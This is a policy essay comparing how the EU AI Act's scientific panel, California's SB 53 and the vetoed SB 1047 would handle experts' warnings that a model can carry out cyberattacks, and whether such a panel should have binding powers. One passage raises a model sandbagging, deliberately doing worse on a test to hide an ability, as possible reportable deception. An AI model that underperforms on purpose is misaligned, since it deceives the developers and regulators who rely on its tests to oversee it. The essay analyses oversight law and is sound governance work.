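SB 53 gives outside experts no formal channel for a warning about what a model might do. The closest thing is a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Governor's office described the mechanism as covering "potential" incidents, which suggests it might include this warning.

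The law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is narrower. It requires the person reporting to give the date of the incident and explain why it qualifies. The experts attacked a replica, and nobody was harmed. Cal OES could still read their report and pass it to another agency, or it could leave it unread.

The experts might have a better argument if they could show that the model had hidden its ability from the developer by deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, which researchers call "sandbagging". Sandbagging might count as reportable deception under SB 53, because the developer designed its tests to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But from outside the company, the experts could rarely rule out a simpler explanation, such as poor test design.

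They could also write to the Attorney General and allege that the published assessment was false. The developer may have had reasonable grounds to believe the assessment when it published it in January, which would be a defence. Its position would be weaker if it publicly repeated after 22 February that the model could not carry out such attacks, because it would be making a new statement when it already had the experts' results. That statement might still be reasonable if the developer had examined the results and found a serious flaw. Otherwise the defence would be hard to maintain.

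This gives the developer a reason to stop talking about the risk. Its lawyers might advise it to thank the experts, avoid repeating the claim and keep selling the model. SB 53 requires each transparency report to include a way to contact the developer, but it does not require the developer to reply. Selling a model that can carry out cyberattacks does not in itself violate SB 53.

The outcome would also depend on how the experts ran their test. The model needed only one instruction and no human oversight, so the risk could count as catastrophic under SB 53 if the potential damage was large enough. If the experts had guided the model through each step, the risk would probably not have met SB 53's definition, even though a criminal could guide the model in the same way. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions to a human attacker.

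The Legislature would have to close that gap. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The model would stay on sale throughout the dispute. Even if the Attorney General won a case over the false statement, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be 0.05% of this developer's annual revenue. A court could order the developer to stop selling the model only under another law.

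### If one of the three is a covered employee

Suppose one of the experts works for the developer and tests its models for dangerous abilities. This employee could report to the Attorney General on 22 February, including through the office's whistleblower hotline, without first telling the company. The experiment would probably give the employee reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a serious danger, if the potential harm was large enough.

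The employee could instead use the developer's anonymous internal process. The developer would then have to give a first update on its investigation by about 22 March. In the EU, the AI Office would have to decide on the panel's alert by the same date.

The biggest change is in the evidence. The two outsiders can show that the model carried out the attack, but the employee may know what the developer's own tests found. If the attack had also succeeded in those tests and the company had published the opposite, its good-faith defence would fail. The Attorney General would then have a much stronger case about the false statement, but would still have no duty to bring it or to reply to the employee.

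SB 53 would protect the employee's report, but not necessarily the work with the two outside experts. The law does not protect sharing the company's internal results with them. If the developer dismissed the employee, it might argue that it did so because of the leak and would have done so even without a report to the Attorney General. The employee should therefore keep the internal results out of the joint experiment. The employee's position would not give the outside experts any protection or right to a reply.

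An engineer outside the safety team could also report that the published assessment was false, because existing law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, so it could have covered an outside expert who had advised the developer.

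### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | Any panel member; outsiders can try to persuade one | Anyone could write to the Attorney General; the auditor could report violations | Anyone can write to the Attorney General; covered employees have special protection |
| Vote needed | 20 panel members for documents, 31 for an alert | None to warn about a model; probably five of nine board members to approve a rule | None |
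| Duty to respond | AI Office must decide on the panel's request or alert | None for the Attorney General or the board | None for the state; a large developer must update employees who use its internal process |
| Deadline | Two weeks for each AI Office decision once the request or alert is complete, then no fixed limit | None for the Attorney General | None for the state; monthly for the developer's updates |
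| Reasons owed | Yes for refusing documents; no express duty for closing an alert | None to the experts | None to the experts |
| Who decides on release | Developer, but the Commission can restrict the model afterwards | Developer, but a court could have ordered withdrawal | Developer |
| Who decides on enforcement | Commission, subject to court review | Attorney General chose whether to sue; a court decided the case | Attorney General chooses whether to sue; a court decides the case |
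| Who decides on the compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| The model during the dispute | On sale unless the Commission restricts it or orders interim measures | On sale unless a court ordered otherwise | On sale unless a court intervenes under another law |

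## Should such a panel be able to bind anyone?

None of the three laws would have let the experts in the water company example take the model off the market themselves. Lawmakers could let a panel bind the regulator, so that the AI Office had to evaluate a model whenever 31 members asked. They could also let a panel bind a company directly, for instance by suspending sales.

Even people who want tougher enforcement have mostly asked for something other than a panel with binding powers. The November 2026 open letter to EU leaders called on the Commission to use all its existing powers and on the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk lists no demand for a stronger scientific panel. In the same month, two Commission advisory groups, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, issued a joint statement, the Ethics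 Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers, with stronger testing for uses that are hard to reverse.

### Who answers for the decision?

The main argument against a binding panel is that nobody could hold it to account. The European Parliament can question commissioners and force the whole Commission to resign, but voters and their representatives have no such power over the panel's 60 scientists.

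EU judges took this view in *Pfizer* (2002). The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed, although its own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to health. The court rejected all of the manufacturer's claims, according to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme. It reasoned that the committee had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. Officials could therefore depart from its opinion, as long as they explained why in comparable scientific depth.

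If the committee's opinion had been binding, the EU could not have imposed the ban. In this case the officials were more cautious than the experts, though people who want experts to have more power over AI often assume the opposite.

Decisions about AI models also involve more than science. Suppose a model helps thousands of researchers design vaccines and slightly helps a few people who want to make a pathogen. Scientists can estimate both effects, but whether the benefit justifies the risk is a political judgement. In a recent case about the biocide cyanamide, an expert committee described the chemical's risks and left the Commission to decide whether they were acceptable.

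The best reply is that a panel can influence a decision without making it. If the AI Office had to answer each alert publicly, its officials would still decide, and the public could see what the experts had told those officials. At present, officials are accountable for closing an alert only in theory, because the public may never learn of it.

A duty to answer can itself create pressure to comply. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) describes how EU agencies issue non-binding guidance that companies and national regulators find hard to ignore. Sometimes they must justify departing from it, or the agency publishes the names of those who don't comply. An AI Office official who had to explain publicly why 31 scientists were wrong might likewise find it easier to do as they asked.

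In an alert, the panel asks only for a decision on whether to look into a model further, and the AI Office can respond with a request for information. Pressure to do that much seems acceptable, though it would be a serious problem if the panel could ask for a recall.

### What EU law lets lawmakers delegate

The EU treaties also limit how much power lawmakers could give the panel. The main rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, comes from a 1958 case. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let outside agencies run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal by charging steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill.

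The Court of Justice held that an institution could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", under its own supervision and subject to review by the courts. The institution could not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty had chosen. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that an administrative body without a basis in the treaty could not adopt acts with the force of law.

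The Court relaxed these limits in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. The Court accepted that an agency could have some discretion in work that needs a high degree of expertise, provided that legislation sets objective criteria and narrow conditions and that courts can review the agency's decisions.

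Later rulings on failing banks were stricter about agencies' powers. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for such banks, transferred Banco Popular to its rival Santander for one euro. As Simoncini recounts, the Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors argued that the agency had made the decision and the Commission had only rubber-stamped it. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the technical and discretionary parts of such a rescue plan were "inextricably linked", and that the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it.

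In December 2025 the Court rejected an argument by ABLV, a Latvian bank, that the Single Resolution Board had no power to decide formally against a rescue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026). Refusing a rescue requires a narrower judgement than designing one, and it neither imposes concrete measures nor commits money. The Board reported that its chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation that it could decide against a rescue "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

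This case law suggests that lawmakers could most easily give an AI panel the power to close a case, which is the power that supporters of a stronger panel want least. A recall would require weighing public safety against economic harm and the interests of users, so the Commission would almost certainly have to make or endorse the decision.

A short suspension might be lawful if the AI Act specified exactly when the panel could order one. ESMA's emergency powers would be the natural model. But ESMA is an agency with its own legal personality and full-time staff, and the 2014 judgment relied partly on the fact that the treaties now recognise agencies. Lawmakers would probably have to turn the panel into an agency first.

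Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared enforcement by the Commission with enforcement by an arm's-length agency. They preferred a mix of the two, since an agency alone would leave the Commission with less control and oversight. One such mix could copy the bank rules, with the panel drafting a measure against a model and the Commission having to endorse or reject it by a deadline.

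That would probably satisfy the Court, but the Commission might approve drafts it had hardly read. In the Banco Popular cases, the EU's lower court let the Commission rely largely on the agency's reasons. Simoncini thinks a proper duty to give reasons could have shown that the Commission had made the decision itself. The same duty would be useful for a stronger AI panel.

Binding powers would also bring lawsuits earlier. A provider probably cannot ask the EU courts to annul an alert now, because it has no binding legal effect. If an alert could suspend sales, the provider could challenge it at once and ask a court to block it in the meantime. A panel of part-time scientists would be poorly equipped to fight such cases. Novelli and colleagues warned that well-funded companies could use legal challenges to delay the stricter rules for models with systemic risk.

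### What California can give a board

A US state has more freedom. California's Legislature must settle the fundamental policy questions and give adequate guidance, but it can leave a great deal to a board. The California Coastal Commission, for example, can refuse permission to build near the sea. The Governor, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each appoint a third of its voting members, and the state's Supreme Court upheld this structure in 2005.

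The same three authorities would have appointed SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models. California could therefore probably have let that board suspend a dangerous model, provided the law set clear criteria and gave a right to go to court. Federal law might still have overridden the state's decision. State rules on delegation do not explain the board's lack of power over models, which was mainly a political choice.

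### Industry knowledge and industry influence

A company has more reason to influence a panel that can suspend sales than one that can only send a warning. Binding powers would therefore make the rules on conflicts of interest more important, and stricter rules can deprive a panel of useful knowledge.

People who currently build frontier models can often tell things that outsiders may miss, such as whether a surprising test result comes from the model or from a mistake in the test, and which safeguards would be easy to add. They may also know which internal documents exist, which helps a panel decide what to ask for.

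An industry seat gives a board this knowledge, but it also gives one company's employee a vote on rules for their employer and its competitors. One vote in nine cannot decide anything alone, so the larger danger is that the other members defer to the only one who has recently trained a large model. SB 1047's ban on financial interests reduced that danger, but it also excluded much of the knowledge that the industry seat was supposed to bring.

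Some boards go much further and put the industry in charge. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled on a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. It held that a state board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Industry would not have controlled a California AI board with one industry member in nine, so this requirement would not have applied.

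The EU bars panel members from having current ties that could affect their independence but allows past ones. The European Commission counts experience in frontier AI and in industry among the panel's strengths. But such experience goes out of date. Someone who left a developer two years ago still understands how its engineers think but may know little about how it trains its newest models.

The ban does not seem to have left the Commission short of candidates, since hundreds of people applied for 60 places. But the number of applicants doesn't show how many of the best specialists in, say, containing AI agents were ineligible because they worked for a developer.

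*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) offers a compromise in the way it was written. A small number of industry experts commented on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors were free to ignore their comments.

Consulting industry staff without giving them a vote would suit a panel writing advice on test methods. It would work less well for an alert, because consulting the developer's staff would warn the developer, and a competitor's staff would have a motive to exaggerate. Members could still ask industry engineers general technical questions without naming the model. For a panel with binding powers, consultation without a vote seems clearly better than an industry seat.

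### Can 31 part-time experts act in time?

No panel vote could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because AI agents can do damage within hours. A panel is useful against dangers that last longer, such as a model that stays on sale with a dangerous ability or a poor testing practice that will cause the next incident.

Some lasting dangers become impossible to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a recall cannot retrieve those copies. An alert sent four weeks later could still prompt a warning to likely victims or restrictions on the next version, but it would be too late to contain the model.

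The panel was not especially quick in its first months. It held its special meeting ten weeks after Commission officials had commented publicly on the hacking incidents. This is weak evidence about how quickly it could issue an alert, because the panel was new and no member is known to have proposed one. Members could vote remotely on an urgent alert in a few days if someone had already written it.

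The steps after a vote may take longer. In Uuk's summary, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast-changing developments.

The Banco Popular case shows that EU bodies can make a binding decision overnight. The European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail on 6 June, and by the next day it had a new owner. But the Single Resolution Board has full-time staff who plan for bank failures. If the EU wants to be able to suspend a model within a day, it would do better to give the Commission similar staff and plans than to give the power to a panel of 60 people who have other jobs.

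### False alarms and silence

A mistaken alert can hurt a provider even if the AI Office closes it after two weeks. Customers who hear about it may delay contracts, and competitors may mention it in sales meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares, and a leak just before a listing could cost a company far more than answering the AI Office's questions.

So far nobody can measure this harm, because no alert has become public. Confidentiality should keep it small in most cases. Staying silent could do much more harm, but that depends on whether an alert would lead anyone to prevent it.

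Let p be the probability that the panel's concern is right, H the harm an alert would prevent if it is, and C the loss from a false alarm. An alert is worth sending when its expected benefit, p × H, is greater than its expected loss, (1 − p) × C, which means when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose a false alarm would cost a provider €20 million, and a successful alert would prevent €500 million of damage. The panel should then send an alert if it is more than about 4% sure that the risk is real. But if the AI Office acted effectively on only one correct alert in ten, the expected benefit of a correct alert would fall to €50 million, and the panel would need to be about 29% sure. Experts therefore have good reason to speak up earlier when the regulator responds well to alerts.

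If alerts were binding, C would rise sharply. A company with annual revenue of $2 billion, all from one model, would lose about $77 million in sales during a two-week suspension. Members would reasonably want stronger evidence before voting, and the panel would become less useful as an early warning.

The calculation doesn't account for the fact that officials would take the panel's alerts less seriously after several false alarms. This is a good reason for members to check their evidence, though a panel that never sends an alert doesn't build credibility either.

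EU courts have generally let regulators act before the evidence is complete. In the cyanamide case, the court held that the Commission could take protective measures without waiting for the seriousness of the risks "to be fully demonstrated". By then the evaluation had lasted more than 17 years. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a manufacturer must show that a biocide is safe enough before the EU approves it, while AI developers need no such approval. Still, a warning affects a company far less than a ban, so it should require less evidence.

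### Reforms that stop short of binding powers

The Commission could make several smaller changes by amending its own implementing regulation. In a recital, the Commission promises to evaluate the panel's maximum size in light of experience and consider changing it in a possible review. Any such review would be a good time to make other changes too.

The easiest change would be to require the AI Office to give written reasons for closing an alert, as the regulation already does for refusing a request for documents. The panel, and any court or ombudsman that reviewed the decision, would then know why the Office had closed the alert. The Office might have to write a page or two for each alert, a small burden if alerts remain rare. However, reasons that only the panel could read would do little to make the Office accountable to the public.

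Publishing alerts after a delay would help with that. The secretariat could publish a closed alert after, say, six months, together with the AI Office's reasons and any reply from the provider. It would have to remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. If the AI Office had opened an investigation, publication could wait until the investigation ended.

Alerts that turned out to be wrong would still harm some providers, and some members might be more reluctant to vote for an alert. But readers would see the AI Office's reasons alongside the accusation, which is fairer to the company than a leak. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement calls for "learning from failures and near misses", and nobody outside the Commission and the panel can learn from an alert that stays secret.

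A lower threshold for urgent alerts would make it easier for the panel to act when many members are travelling or teaching. The Commission could set the threshold at 20 votes, the number needed to request documents. The table shows the share of voters who would have to support an alert at different levels of turnout.

| Members who vote in time | Share needed for 31 votes | Share needed for 20 votes |
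|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 45 | 69% | 44% |
| 36 | 86% | 56% |
| 30 | Impossible | 67% |

To limit false alarms, an urgent alert could lapse unless a majority of the whole panel confirmed it within two weeks. The panel cannot introduce the lower threshold through its rules of procedure, because the regulation requires at least a simple majority. The AI Office would also need a shorter deadline for urgent alerts, perhaps three days, because otherwise the panel could vote over a weekend and then wait two weeks for its decision.

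Paying members for alerts they start would have a more modest effect. It would let a member take a week off other work to investigate a model that the AI Office had not asked about. To avoid rewarding members for raising alarms, the Commission could pay for hours worked, up to a limit, whether or not the panel approved the alert. It could also require ten members to agree that the concern was worth the time. If three members each worked for ten days, the Commission would pay for 30 days, which is less than most investigations cost. Payment would mainly help members whose employers won't let them do panel work during paid hours.

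Giving the panel a right to documents would change the most. If a third of the panel voted to request documents, the Commission would have to send the request to the provider, and a provider that refused could be fined. The panel could then bind both the Commission and the provider, but only to obtain evidence.

The Commission could not create a full right to information on its own. Article 91 of the AI Act requires a request to be necessary and proportionate, so the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. Companies would object that more people would see their secrets, and a badly run panel could use the right to search for problems without specific grounds.

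The Commission could probably introduce a narrower version itself. It could let the rapporteur and contributors read documents that the AI Office already holds about a model while they draft an alert, under the existing confidentiality rules. The provider would have no extra work, and the panel would be less likely to send an alert that the AI Office already knew to be wrong.
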